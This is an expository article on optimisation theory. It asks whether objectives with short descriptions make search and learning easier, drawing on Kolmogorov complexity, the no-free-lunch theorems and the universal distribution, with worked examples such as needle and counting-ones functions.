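# Whether simpler objectives and reward specifications make search and training more likely to succeed

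## What it means for an objective to be simple and for a search to succeed

Optimisation means searching a set of candidates for the best one, or one that is good enough. The candidates may be timetables, circuit layouts or the settings of a neural network. An objective function gives each candidate a score, which the search tries to raise or lower. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where the candidates are mixtures of chemicals, the score is the chance of recovery, and each evaluation requires an experiment.

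The designer of an objective can usually choose how much to include. A walking robot's reward can be one line of code that measures the distance covered, or it can add terms for posture, energy use and smoothness. The shorter version might make the search easier, because a rule with a short description contains a pattern and a search method can exploit patterns. If so, a designer could predict which of two drafts would make the search easier by comparing their lengths, before running either. Researchers have wanted such a predictor for decades, but *GA-Hardness Revisited* (Guo and Hsu, 2003) reported that none of the many proposed measures of what makes a function hard for genetic algorithms (search methods modelled on evolution) had proved reliable. Whether description length does any better depends on which description is short and what counts as success.

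### How search and training use an objective

A black-box search method gets information about the objective only by choosing candidates and evaluating them, using the scores so far to choose the next one. Everitt and colleagues describe the setting with a finite set X of candidates, a finite set Y of possible scores and a function f from X to Y. They measure the work a search takes by the number of evaluations, since these usually account for most of the computing time in practice.

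An evolutionary algorithm is a black-box method that keeps one or more candidates and repeatedly makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and retains the better ones. A very simple version for strings of 20 bits keeps a single string, flips each bit of a copy with probability 1/20, and replaces the old string with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

Gradient descent requires more than a score for each candidate, which is a list of numbers such as the weights of a neural network. The method calculates how the objective would change if each number changed slightly. It then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. When engineers train a network, the objective is normally a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples.

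Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, that acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after its actions. The goal of training is to raise the agent's expected total reward. The designer assigns rewards to events or situations, but the search is over policies, the rules the agent uses to choose its actions. A policy's score depends on both the reward and the environment, so a one-line reward can define a very complicated objective over policies.

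### Measuring description length

Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity*, a set of lecture notes, begins with three strings of 24 bits:

- 010101010101010101010101
- 100111011101011100100110
- 110100110010110100101100

A fair coin produces each of these strings with the same probability, but they need descriptions of different lengths. The alternating string can be described as "01, twelve times". The string that begins 1101 looks irregular but follows a rule. The bit at position i is 1 exactly when i, written in binary, contains an odd number of ones. The string that begins 1001 has no evident rule, so one has to recite it in full.

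Kolmogorov complexity gives simplicity a precise definition. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x, where U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string is compressible if K(x) is much smaller than the length of x, and incompressible otherwise. The definition extends to functions because listing a function's scores for all candidates in a fixed order gives one long string, its table of values. Everitt and colleagues define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that prints this table given X and Y as input. They also use this complexity to build the universal distribution, a probability distribution that gives each function a weight of about 2 to the power of minus its complexity.

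K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. An interpreter for language A written in language B turns any program in A into a program in B when placed in front of it. The complexity of any string in B therefore exceeds its complexity in A by at most the length of the interpreter. This constant hardly matters for tables of millions of bits, but it matters a lot for short strings and small differences, so a gap of a few bits between two objectives is not evidence that one is simpler.

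A more awkward limitation is that no program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to check strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. But that longer program would describe the string in little more than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not exceed two million. An upper bound is easy to get by compressing the string with any software and adding the decompressor's length to the compressed length, but this method can never show that no shorter description exists.

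Few strings can be compressed by much, because there are too few short programs to produce them. Programs are bit strings too, and only 2^(n−k) − 1 bit strings are shorter than n − k bits. Each program prints at most one output, so fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings of length n have a description that saves more than k bits. This is fewer than one string in 2^k. Fortnow points out that, with k = 10, 99.9 per cent of all strings have a complexity of at least their length minus ten bits.

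The proportion of functions that can be compressed is extremely small, because their tables are long. *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (English, 2000) considers functions that assign a 32-bit value to every 32-bit integer. The table for such a function has 2^37 bits. Shortening it by just one part in 1,024 would save 2^27 bits, which is possible for fewer than one function in 2^134,217,728. There are still many compressible functions, and they include nearly every function that a person would write down.

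Since K cannot be computed, experimenters use substitutes. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced in 1976. To calculate it, one reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, where each word is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. A string full of repeats yields few words, because a single word can cover a long repeated stretch. The number of words times log2 n, where n is the length of the string, gives an estimate of K in bits.

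On Fortnow's strings, this measure detects the obvious pattern but misses the hidden one. The alternating string splits into three words (0, 1 and one long repeat) and scores about 14 bits. The patternless string splits into seven words (1, 0, 01, 110, 111010, 11100, 100110) and scores about 32 bits, more than the 24 it would take to write it out. The string with the hidden rule also splits into seven words, so at this length it gets the same score as the patternless string, even though it has a one-line description and the patternless string has none. Longer strings made by the same rule contain more repeats, so they score lower than patternless strings of the same length.

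The overestimate for short random strings is a known problem. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024), which studies the tendency of some systems to produce compressible outputs far more often than others, averages the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then rescales the result. Other errors remain even with longer strings or rescaling. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but according to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), standard compressors cannot handle this kind of pseudo-random output. A low Lempel-Ziv score is therefore good evidence that a table is compressible, but a high score may only mean that the compressor missed the pattern.

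Low Lempel-Ziv scores are exponentially rare, so in this respect the substitute behaves as the counting argument requires of true description lengths. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) estimated how many strings have each level of Lempel-Ziv complexity, for lengths from 64 to 640 bits. Random sampling would almost never find a simple string of that length, so they worked down through nested sets of increasingly simple strings and multiplied the estimated ratios of the sets' sizes. The number of strings grew roughly in proportion to 2^K, where K is the Lempel-Ziv score.

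### Three functions on 20-bit strings

Three small examples illustrate these differences. In each, the candidates are the 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. If each score takes 20 bits, a table listing every candidate's score takes 20 × 1,048,576 = 20,971,520 bits, or about 2.6 megabytes.

The counting-ones function, OneMax, scores a bit string by how many ones it contains. A program for it consists of a loop and an addition, and stays the same whether the strings have 20 bits or 20 million. The function's complexity is therefore constant once the length n is known, and might be about a hundred bits in a compact language.

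A needle function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. Its description consists of a fixed part ("1 here, 0 elsewhere") and the needle's address, which takes at most log2 of the number of candidates, in this case 20 bits. Everitt and colleagues show by counting that a much shorter description is seldom possible. There are about a million possible needles and too few short programs to describe them all, so at least half of the needle functions need more than 19 bits. Coin flips choose the point in the example here, but some special addresses have shorter descriptions. The classic benchmark, which *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) extends to needles with a wider tip, puts the needle at the string of all ones, an address that takes very few bits to describe.

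The third function gives each string a score between 0 and 1,048,575, determined by a separate set of 20 coin flips. Almost certainly, no description of this function is much shorter than the full table of scores. By the counting argument, the chance that some description is more than 100 bits shorter than the table is below one in 2^100.

| Function | Shortest description of the table | Shortest description of a best string |
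|---|---|---|
| Counting ones | a constant, perhaps 100 bits | a constant ("all ones") |
| Needle at a point chosen by coin flips | a constant plus about 20 bits | about 20 bits |
| Table of coin flips | about 21 million bits | about 20 bits |

The needle takes 20 more bits to describe than counting ones, but a change of programming language might add a constant larger than that. The difference is meaningful only as a trend, because the needle's address grows as the strings get longer and the rule for counting ones does not. Both functions have much shorter descriptions than the coin-flip table.

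### The specification, the table and the solution

A person who calls an objective simple may be referring to its specification, the objective as its designer wrote it down. The specification's length can overstate or understate the objective's complexity. Code may contain redundant cases that make it far longer than K. A specification may also look short because it depends on something it doesn't include. "Keep the room tidy" is four words, but a program that scores every possible state of a room needs a definition of tidiness. Similarly, a line of code that calls a trained network to get a score is complete only together with the network's weights.

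Kolmogorov complexity measures the table of values, so it does not depend on how the objective is worded. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) gives examples of both simple and complex objectives. Low-order polynomials and the energy functions of basic physics have short programs. The assignment problem, which matches n people to n jobs, typically does not, because its objective includes a matrix of n² numbers that say how well each person suits each job. If those numbers are random, the description must list them all. The set of permitted candidates can also be complex, for instance when a physical system has an irregular boundary. One can move that complexity into the objective by giving a terrible score to everything outside the set.

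Dingle and Hutter bound the complexity of the best solution with a simple recipe that generates all the candidates, scores them, sorts them and prints the best one. The recipe needs only a description of the candidate set, a description of the objective and a few fixed instructions, so the best solution cannot be much more complex than the set and the objective together. A short objective over a simple set therefore always has a best solution with a short description. But a short description can still be as long as the solution itself. The needle's address adds only 20 bits to the description of a table of 21 million bits, yet a 20-bit string cannot be more complex than that. The bound also ignores running time, and scoring every candidate is infeasible once the strings have a few hundred bits.

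The converse of the bound fails, because a complex objective can have a simple optimum. Take an objective that adds up a weight for every pair of ones in the string, where the weights are arbitrary positive whole numbers. A full description must list all the weights, so it can be arbitrarily long. But the best string is still all ones, because every weight is positive, whatever its size. Dingle and Hutter call this "simplicity from complexity", since most of what the designer wrote has no effect on the answer.

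### Four kinds of success

The strictest standard for a successful search is finding the best point. Everitt and colleagues use it in most of their theorems, counting the evaluations until the search first reaches the maximum. It is more useful in proofs than in practice, because an engineer rarely needs the single best design and often could not recognise it.

The usual practical aim of a search is to find a good point. Measures of success include the largest value among the first hundred evaluations, the number of values above some threshold, and the chance that at least one value exceeds the threshold. "Good" may also refer to rank or to value, and the two can differ greatly. On the needle function, every string except one ties for second place with a value of zero.

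Fitting the training data is one standard of success for learning. The designer has a table of correct answers, such as the right label for every possible image, and the network sees a sample of it. The network fits the data if it reproduces the answers in that sample. The table is a different function from the loss, which uses the table to score settings of the weights. When researchers ask whether networks learn compressible targets more easily, they nearly always mean the table.

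Generalising means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in the training sample, and the generalisation error is the share of those answers that are wrong. A program that stores its training examples fits them perfectly but may still do no better than chance on new inputs. English distinguishes search from learning in the same way. He grades an optimiser by the quality of the values it finds, and a learner by how often it guesses a value correctly before seeing it. An optimiser can therefore do well without predicting anything, as long as it finds good values.

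## No-free-lunch theorems and search on patternless functions

A search method can exploit a pattern only where there is one, and most functions have none. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all black-box search methods have the same average performance over the set of all functions. On average, a method that climbs towards higher scores does no better than one that heads for lower scores or one that picks candidates at random. The objectives that people write down are compressible, and compressible functions make up almost none of that average, so the result has little to do with those objectives, although it is often taken to apply to search in general.

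### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers black-box search with a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A method's performance can be any quantity that depends only on the scores it has collected, such as the highest of the first hundred, so computing time is excluded. Many real methods return to candidates they have already tried, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations.

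Take any two methods, a and b, and any number of evaluations q. According to the theorem, a reaches any given level of performance on exactly as many functions as b does. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, express this as an equation between two sums over all functions f from X to Y. With s(f, q, a) for the sequence of q scores that method a collects on f, it reads:

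Σ_f δ(k, c(s(f, q, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(s(f, q, b)))

Here c turns a sequence of scores into a performance figure, and δ is 1 if that figure equals k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which a method's performance equals k. The counts match for every k, so the two methods have the same average, best and worst performance, and the same spread.

Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives a short proof. In it, an opponent scores the candidates that a search submits, without having chosen a function in advance. The opponent draws the score of each new candidate at random from Y. Once every candidate has a score, the scores define a function, and every function is equally likely, so the procedure is equivalent to drawing a function uniformly at the start. Because the draws do not depend on which candidate the search picked, no way of picking candidates can change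 the scores the search is likely to get.

Suppose a search has evaluated 1,000 strings of 20 bits and found that strings with more ones always scored higher. Among all the functions that agree with those results, each possible score occurs equally often at any string not yet evaluated. If these functions are all equally likely, a string with still more ones is as likely to get the lowest score as the highest, so the pattern doesn't help predict the scores of new strings.

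If a method beats random search on some functions, it must lose to random search on others by the same total amount. The number of wins and losses need not match, because a few large wins can offset many small losses. Culberson also calculates that, among functions that give every n-bit string a different score, any method finds the best string within q evaluations on only a fraction q/2^n of them. For strings of 100 bits and a trillion evaluations, this is less than one function in 10^18.

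### A case with three points

The tutorial *New Insights about No Free Lunch* (Whitley, 2004) works through a case small enough to check by hand. The case has three points and three scores, A, B and C, with A the best. Each score belongs to exactly one point, so there are six possible functions. A search evaluates two points and returns the better score. Each column of the table is one function, and "BAC" means that point 1 scores B, point 2 scores A and point 3 scores C.

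| Points evaluated | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | A | A | B | A | B |
| 1 and 3 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| 2 and 3 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

Every row has four As and two Bs. The rows differ only in which functions give the worse result.

Choosing the second point after seeing the first score does not help. Suppose a search starts at point 1 and finds B. Only the functions BAC and BCA are still possible, and A is at point 2 in one and at point 3 in the other. The same thing happens if the first score is C. There are 24 ways to choose a starting point and a rule for picking the second point based on the first score. For all 24, the best score found is A on four functions and B on two.

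### Which sets of functions produce a tie

Whitley's table includes only six of the 27 functions from three points to three scores, so a tie does not require an average over every function. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search methods tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any member function's scores among the points always gives a function in the set.

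For example, the set of four needle functions on four points is closed under permutation, because shuffling the scores of any of them always gives one of the four. Adding the function with scores 1, 1, 0, 0 breaks this closure, because the five other arrangements of its scores are not in the set. At least two search methods must then perform differently on the enlarged set.

Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. A function's histogram records how many candidates receive each score. All methods perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions with the same histogram have the same probability. Functions with different histograms may have different probabilities, so the distribution need not be uniform.

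Their proof that the condition is necessary also shows how weak the effect of a violation can be. Suppose f and g have the same scores in different arrangements, and f is more probable. One method goes through all the candidates in a fixed order. Another uses a different order, chosen so that it collects from g the same sequence of scores that the first collects from f. Let the performance measure be 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other. The first method's average performance is then the probability of f, and the second's is the probability of g, so the averages differ. But nobody would choose this measure in practice. A violation guarantees that some methods differ on some measure, but the difference may be too small or too odd to matter. Igel and Toussaint therefore promise only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

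### How long a search takes when all methods tie

When the condition holds, the expected length of a search does not depend on the method. If m of the |X| points are optimal, Igel and Toussaint give the expected number of evaluations until the search first finds one of them as

(|X| + 1) / (m + 1)

The formula follows from a symmetry. Whatever order a search uses, the optimal points fall at random places in it. They divide the other |X| − m points into m + 1 gaps, which all have the same expected length, (|X| − m)/(m + 1). The search goes through the first gap and then reaches an optimal point, so adding one to the gap's expected length gives the formula.

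In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tested this on all 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to four points, counting how many evaluations each of the 24 possible fixed orders needed to find a 0. Every order needed 30 evaluations in total. The formula gives the same total. One function has four zeros and takes 1 evaluation, four functions have three zeros and take 5/4 each, six have two zeros and take 5/3 each, and four have one zero and take 5/2 each. These add up to 26, and the function with no zeros, which Sroka counts as 4, brings the total to 30. When he built new benchmarks by adding and subtracting the same functions, the orders no longer performed equally.

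If a needle is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, the expected number of evaluations needed to find it is 1,048,577/2, or a little over half a million. No method can improve on this average.

### Why few practical problems meet the condition

Sets of functions closed under permutation are rare. Igel and Toussaint count them by noting that, for each histogram, a closed set contains either all the functions with that histogram or none of them. With four points and two scores there are five histograms, so only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. With eight points and two scores, 511 of about 10^77 non-empty sets are closed.

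This count is weak evidence about practice, because nobody picks a class of problems by drawing a set of functions at random. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, which starts from the fact that practical candidates usually have neighbours. Two timetables are neighbours, for example, if they differ by one swapped lesson. If the best candidate is never next to the worst in any problem of a class, the class cannot be closed, because some shuffle of the scores would put them side by side. A class that limits the number of local optima (points that score better than all their neighbours) also cannot be closed, if some shuffle of a function's scores would exceed the limit. The parity function, which outputs whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, has as many local optima as its scores allow. Flipping any bit changes its output, so half of all strings are local optima.

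Some methods benefit from this kind of regularity. Whitley describes one by Christensen and Oppacher that searches for low values of a function on a line. It first estimates the median value from a sample. If the current point is below the median, it tries the next point; otherwise it jumps to a new point at random. It collects more below-median points than random search does, provided that low points seldom have high neighbours. One sufficient condition is that peaks and troughs cover at least six points on average.

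Whitley tested a variant that looks for the best tenth of the points. On the Ackley function, a standard benchmark with many local optima, nearly 80 per cent of its evaluations fell in that tenth, compared with about 10 per cent for random sampling. The method needs good points to lie close together, which a short description of the function does not guarantee. Whitley points out that random number generators are in a sense compressible, yet their designers try to leave as little structure in the output as possible.

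### What the theorem implies for compressible functions

Nearly all functions are incompressible, so they dominate the uniform average. Suppose performance runs from 0 to 1, and on every function whose table can be shortened by more than 100 bits, some method scores 1 and random search scores 0. For the two averages to be equal, as the original theorem requires, random search must make up the difference on the remaining functions. Those functions outnumber the compressible ones by more than 10^30 to one, so its average lead on them would be less than 10^−30, too small for any experiment to detect. The theorem is therefore compatible with enormous differences between methods on compressible functions.

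Shuffling the scores of a simple function nearly always destroys its simplicity. If an objective gives each of N candidates a different score, there are N! ways to arrange the scores, and Whitley shows that the average description length of the resulting functions grows in proportion to N log N, which is about as long as the full table of scores. The counting-ones function on 20-bit strings has only 21 different scores, so its shuffled versions are somewhat easier to describe, but a typical one still needs about 3.4 million bits, compared with perhaps a hundred for the original. An engineer who may need to count ones but will never face these shuffled versions is therefore far from the conditions under which all search algorithms tie.

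Compressibility makes an advantage possible but does not guarantee one. All methods tie on the set of needle functions, even though every function in it is highly compressible, because shuffling a needle function only moves the needle. Two ways of writing down the candidates can also tie. Gray code writes whole numbers in binary so that consecutive numbers differ in only one bit, and designers sometimes use it to make a search easier. Culberson observes that applying Gray code repeatedly to a function of n bits returns the original in fewer than 2n steps. If the original is quick to compute, so are all the functions along the way. Yet on average over this small set, switching to Gray code makes no difference to any method, because it only moves each function to the next one in the cycle.

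### Good points are easy to find in patternless functions

The theorem only compares methods with each other, so equal performance could mean that they all do badly or all do well. English argued that they do well on almost every function if the aim is to find a good point rather than the best one.

His argument is about individual functions rather than averages. A search that evaluates every candidate lists the function's scores in a new order. Anyone with this list and the search program can reconstruct the original table of scores, so the complexity of the list differs from that of the table by at most roughly the length of the program. A short program therefore cannot turn an incompressible table into a compressible list. With high probability, the first part of the list is nearly incompressible too.

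In an incompressible list, good scores must be about as common as bad ones. If only 40 per cent of a million scores were in the upper half of the range, using shorter codes for the more common half would save roughly 30,000 bits. By the counting argument, this is possible for only about one table in 2^30,000. Good scores cannot cluster late in the list either, because that would also be a pattern. So about half of the scores a search finds early on will be in the upper half of the range, about a quarter in the top quarter, and so on.

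Random sampling is then a good strategy. Each sample has a 1 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent of candidates, so the chance that q samples include at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.99^q. This is 63 per cent for 100 samples and 99 per cent for 459. The chance does not depend on the size of the search space, so 459 samples work as well for 2^300 candidates as for a million. English gives a more demanding example, in which a search evaluates a million of 2^32 points and succeeds if at least one is in the top 1 in 100,000. It fails for fewer than 5 in 100,000 of the possible arrangements of the scores.

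The best point is much harder to find. The table below assumes a patternless function on 20-bit strings with a single best string.

| Target | Strings that qualify | Expected evaluations | Chance of success within 459 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best string | 1 | about 524,000 | 0.04% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 105 | about 9,900 | 4.5% |
| Top 1% | 10,486 | about 100 | 99% |
| Top 10% | 104,858 | about 10 | over 99.99% |

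Scores on a patternless function are spread evenly over the range, so a candidate in the top 1 per cent by rank is also very close to the maximum in value. This fails for many compressible functions, including needle functions. On the counting-ones function with strings of 1,000 bits, most strings have close to 500 ones, and a string barely in the top 1 per cent has about 537. Random sampling quickly finds such a string, but its score is still far from the maximum of 1,000.

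English concludes that needle functions, which he describes as the non-constant functions of lowest complexity, are the hardest to optimise. They are harder than patternless functions if the aim is to find a good value, but the two are equally hard if the aim is to find the single best string, which takes about half a million evaluations on average for 20 bits. Low complexity does not make functions hard in general. The counting-ones function is just as simple as a needle, yet a search can solve it for 20 bits in 21 evaluations by scoring any string, flipping each bit in turn and keeping the flips that raise the score.

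English's result therefore mostly concerns functions that nobody will ever optimise. If each candidate is 300 bits long, the table of values for a patternless function has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. An objective that an engineer can store and evaluate on such a space must be compressible.

### The supervised-learning version

Wolpert had proved similar theorems for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The goal there is to generalise, so the theorems concern only errors on inputs outside the training sample.

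Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. The six known labels are consistent with all four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and none right in the fourth. If the four cases are equally likely, its expected error is 1/2. The same holds for any learner, any training sample that leaves some inputs out, and any number of inputs.

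Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorems to cross-validation, which scientists often use to choose between learning methods. They train each method on part of the data, test it on the rest and keep the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation instead keeps the one with the most errors. Both procedures are rules for getting from data to predictions, so they have the same expected error under the uniform average.

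The two procedures may still perform differently on real data. The uniform average treats the label of each unseen input as a coin flip, independent of the other labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who pointed out in 1995 that this amounts to defining a universe in which learning is impossible. All learners are therefore equally good there. Wolpert himself wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

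Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that needs no uniform average. Any rule that goes from data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well, so every such rule must be biased towards some situations. But many standard methods also require a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user thinks worth considering. Learning theory can then show that, relative to that model, it is sensible to choose the rule with the fewest training errors but not the one with the most. Wolpert is wary of such guarantees because they usually count errors on all inputs, including those in the training sample. He argues that they imply nothing about unseen inputs without an assumption about which functions are likely.

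A learner can only guess the unseen labels of a patternless function, while random sampling soon finds a good point. English's title refers to this contrast by calling optimisation easy and learning hard.

### The theorems as practical advice

The usual objection to applying the theorems is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all functions. Wolpert and Macready agree, but they deny that this by itself justifies any particular method. A method's expected performance is the sum of its performance on each function, weighted by that function's probability, so a method does well if it performs well on the probable functions. The existence of structure does not show that a given method suits it, since a different structure might suit the opposite method. To justify a method, one must know something about the structure and build that knowledge into the search.

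Wolpert supports this with a further theorem, in which all methods still perform equally well when averaged over all probability distributions on functions instead of over the functions themselves. He and Macready take this to show that the uniform distribution is typical. But the proof works because a uniform average over all distributions gives every function the same weight, as the original average did, so it gives no new reason to accept the uniform assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar complaint about the corresponding argument for learning, and add that Wolpert must justify the uniform distribution. Wolpert puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a method works. In his 2020 chapter he describes the uniform average as a tool for proving results about other distributions, and says that nobody should read the theorems as an argument for assuming it.

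Culberson also objects that the theorems cover only black-box search, whereas in practice an engineer often has the formula or code for the function being searched. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a method that discards groups of candidates by calculating that none of them can beat the best one found so far. Culberson thinks the standard conjectures of complexity theory restrict search far more than the no-free-lunch theorems do, because the conjectures apply even when the algorithm has a full description of the problem. Whitley adds that nobody has proved a no-free-lunch result for the problems in NP, the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question.

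Researchers still use the theorems to decide which methods to test. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026), which compares optimisers for software engineering, cites the theorem as making exhaustive comparison pointless, so it groups methods by what they assume about the objective and tests 20 representatives. The grouping is sensible because a method's assumptions determine where it can do well. But the theorem does not make a larger comparison pointless, because software-engineering problems are a small, structured class on which one method may be the best. The theorem does give a reason not to assume that the winner will also win elsewhere. Whitley notes that if one method beats another on a set of benchmarks, it must lose on the remaining shuffled versions of those benchmarks, though the loss may never matter because most of these versions are usually incompressible.

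It is more useful to say which class of objectives a method is for. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) notes that the theorem's assumptions fail for continuous functions, but that this alone has limited practical value, and argues for designing methods for narrower classes. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) specifies such a class for a method that searches separately for a solution's structure and its numerical settings. The paper predicts an advantage on problems where a good structure leaves an easy numerical problem and where good structures resemble the language model's training data. It predicts a tie where these conditions fail, and reports ties on several test problems.

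A much broader assumption is that short descriptions are more probable than long ones. Some researchers have used it to argue against the no-free-lunch theorems for learning. Wolpert answers that it is just another choice of distribution, and that the theorems allow some methods to do better than others under such a choice.

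## How much it helps to assume that objectives are compressible

All search methods perform equally well on average when every function is equally likely. If simple functions are more likely than complex ones, some methods do better than others, but the average time needed to find the best point hardly improves, because needle functions, which are flat except at one point, are simple too. Assuming that the best candidate itself has a short description helps more. A search can then try candidates with short descriptions first, although this may shift work from evaluating candidates to the computation beforehand.

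### A prior that favours short programs

The universal distribution gives a function f the weight

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f))

where c is a constant that makes the weights add up to one. The programs that count towards K(f) have to be self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. Up to a constant factor, one gets the same distribution by feeding coin flips to a universal computer and seeing which function it prints. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so functions with short programs appear most often.

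Suppose the shortest program for the counting-ones function on 20-bit strings has 100 bits, which gives the function a weight of about 2^(−100). A needle at an address chosen by coin flips needs a program about 20 bits longer, so its weight is about a million times smaller. But there are about a million such needles, so their combined weight is about the same as that of counting ones. Patternless tables as a group also keep a fixed share of the total weight, because there are enough of them to make up for the minuscule weight of each.

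*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that, for any computable probability distribution P, the universal distribution m(f) is at least 2^(−K(P)) × P(f), up to a constant factor. The universal distribution therefore behaves like a mixture of all computable distributions, with more weight on those that are easier to describe.

Everitt and colleagues offer three reasons to use this distribution as a prior, the probabilities assigned before any evaluation. First, if some unknown computer program generated the objective, treating the program's code as a series of coin flips is a weak assumption. Second, the prior gives very little weight to any single random-looking function, without favouring any particular class of functions, such as polynomials. Third, it agrees with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If the first hundred scores lie on a simple polynomial,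 the prior favours functions that continue along it.

*Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) provides a further argument. Suppose an unknown computable process P generates the problems. For any k, the probability is at least 1 − 1/k that P generates a problem x whose probability P(x) is at least m(x)/k. The general rule also limits P(x) from above, so if P has a short description, m(x) is usually a fair estimate of P(x).

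These arguments support the prior as a default for someone who knows nothing else about the source of the problems, but an engineer usually knows more. The prior also cannot determine which of two short reward functions is more probable, because K depends on the programming language, and changing the language can shift the functions' relative weights by a factor as large as 2^100.

In practice, there may also be no efficient way to sample from the universal distribution, as the survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies a version that counts only programs that finish within a time limit, and shows that this version can be sampled efficiently if certain standard kinds of computational problem are as hard as most researchers believe.

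### Limits on description length break the tie

*Two Broad Classes of Functions* (Streeter, 2003) shows that a bound on the objective's description length is enough to make the no-free-lunch theorems fail. It considers a genetic algorithm with 500-byte candidates and 4-byte scores. A full table of scores would take 2^4005 bits, while the compiled code that calculates them might take tens of megabytes, which is smaller by a factor of more than 10^1000.

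Streeter's proof starts from the fact that there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so fewer than 2^(k+1) functions have descriptions that short. The proof then uses a simple function from this set that spreads its scores evenly, such as the remainder when the candidate, read as a number, is divided by the number of possible scores. If that function's scores can be arranged in more ways than there are functions in the set, some arrangements must be missing from the set. The set is then not closed under permutation, so at least two search methods perform differently on it.

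The limit can be so large that no computer could store a program long enough to restore the tie. For candidates of 32 bytes and scores of one byte, the proof works for every limit from a few tens of bytes up to 9.26 × 10^77 bits, which Streeter compares with the number of atoms in the universe, about 10^80. For the 500-byte candidates, it works up to 4.22 × 10^1205 bits.

A similar counting argument applies to the universal distribution. If a function has a k-bit description, at most 2^k functions can be as probable as it is. A simple function with more than 2^k rearrangements must therefore be more probable than some of them, which violates the histogram condition for a tie.

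Streeter is clear that he proved only that some method beats some other method on some measure of performance. He had not shown that any method beats random search, or that the measure is one an engineer would use.

### A guaranteed advantage of one evaluation

Everitt and colleagues closed part of that gap with two theorems. Their proof that ties fail under the universal distribution compares two needle functions. One has its needle at the first point of the search space, so its description has the same length however large the space is. The other has its needle at a point with no short description, so describing the function takes at least log2|X| − 1 bits. The two functions have the same histogram, but their probabilities differ once the space is large enough.

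Their other theorem concerns their usual measure, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum. Two methods begin by evaluating every point except the first and a handful whose addresses are incompressible. If all the scores so far are zero, one method next tries the first point and then a particular one of that handful, while the other tries them in the opposite order. The methods are otherwise identical.

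Given all those zeros, the probability that the first point is a maximum stays above a fixed value as the search space grows, while the probability for the incompressible point shrinks towards zero. The method that tries the simple address first is therefore faster on average once the space is large enough.

This is a real advantage on a sensible measure, but the proof guarantees an advantage of only one evaluation, and only when almost the whole space has been searched. Other pairs of methods may differ by much more. For example, a method that tried all the simple addresses first would find some needles almost immediately.

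### Needle functions keep the average high

Even with this prior, every method must search at least a fixed proportion of the space on average. Everitt and colleagues prove this using only the weight that the prior gives to needle functions.

If the fixed part of a needle function's description takes b bits and the needle's address takes about log2|X| bits, the function's weight is at least about 2^(−b)/|X|. There is one needle function for each of the |X| points, so their total weight is at least about 2^(−b). This bound does not depend on the size of the search space, because the number of needles grows at the same rate as the bound on each one's weight shrinks.

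All methods tie on the needle functions and need (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average. The other functions cannot take a negative number of evaluations, so leaving them out can only lower the total. For any search method,

expected evaluations ≥ 2^(−b) × (|X| + 1)/2

The right-hand side grows in proportion to the size of the search space. The result even covers methods that no computer could run, such as the method that always makes the best choice under the universal distribution.

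Everitt and colleagues caution that this bound may be weak because the constant may be tiny. If b is 100, the bound for 20-bit strings is far below one evaluation and therefore uninformative. But the search space doubles with every extra bit, so its growth soon outweighs the small constant. For 300-bit strings, the same formula gives about 2^199 evaluations, or 8 × 10^59.

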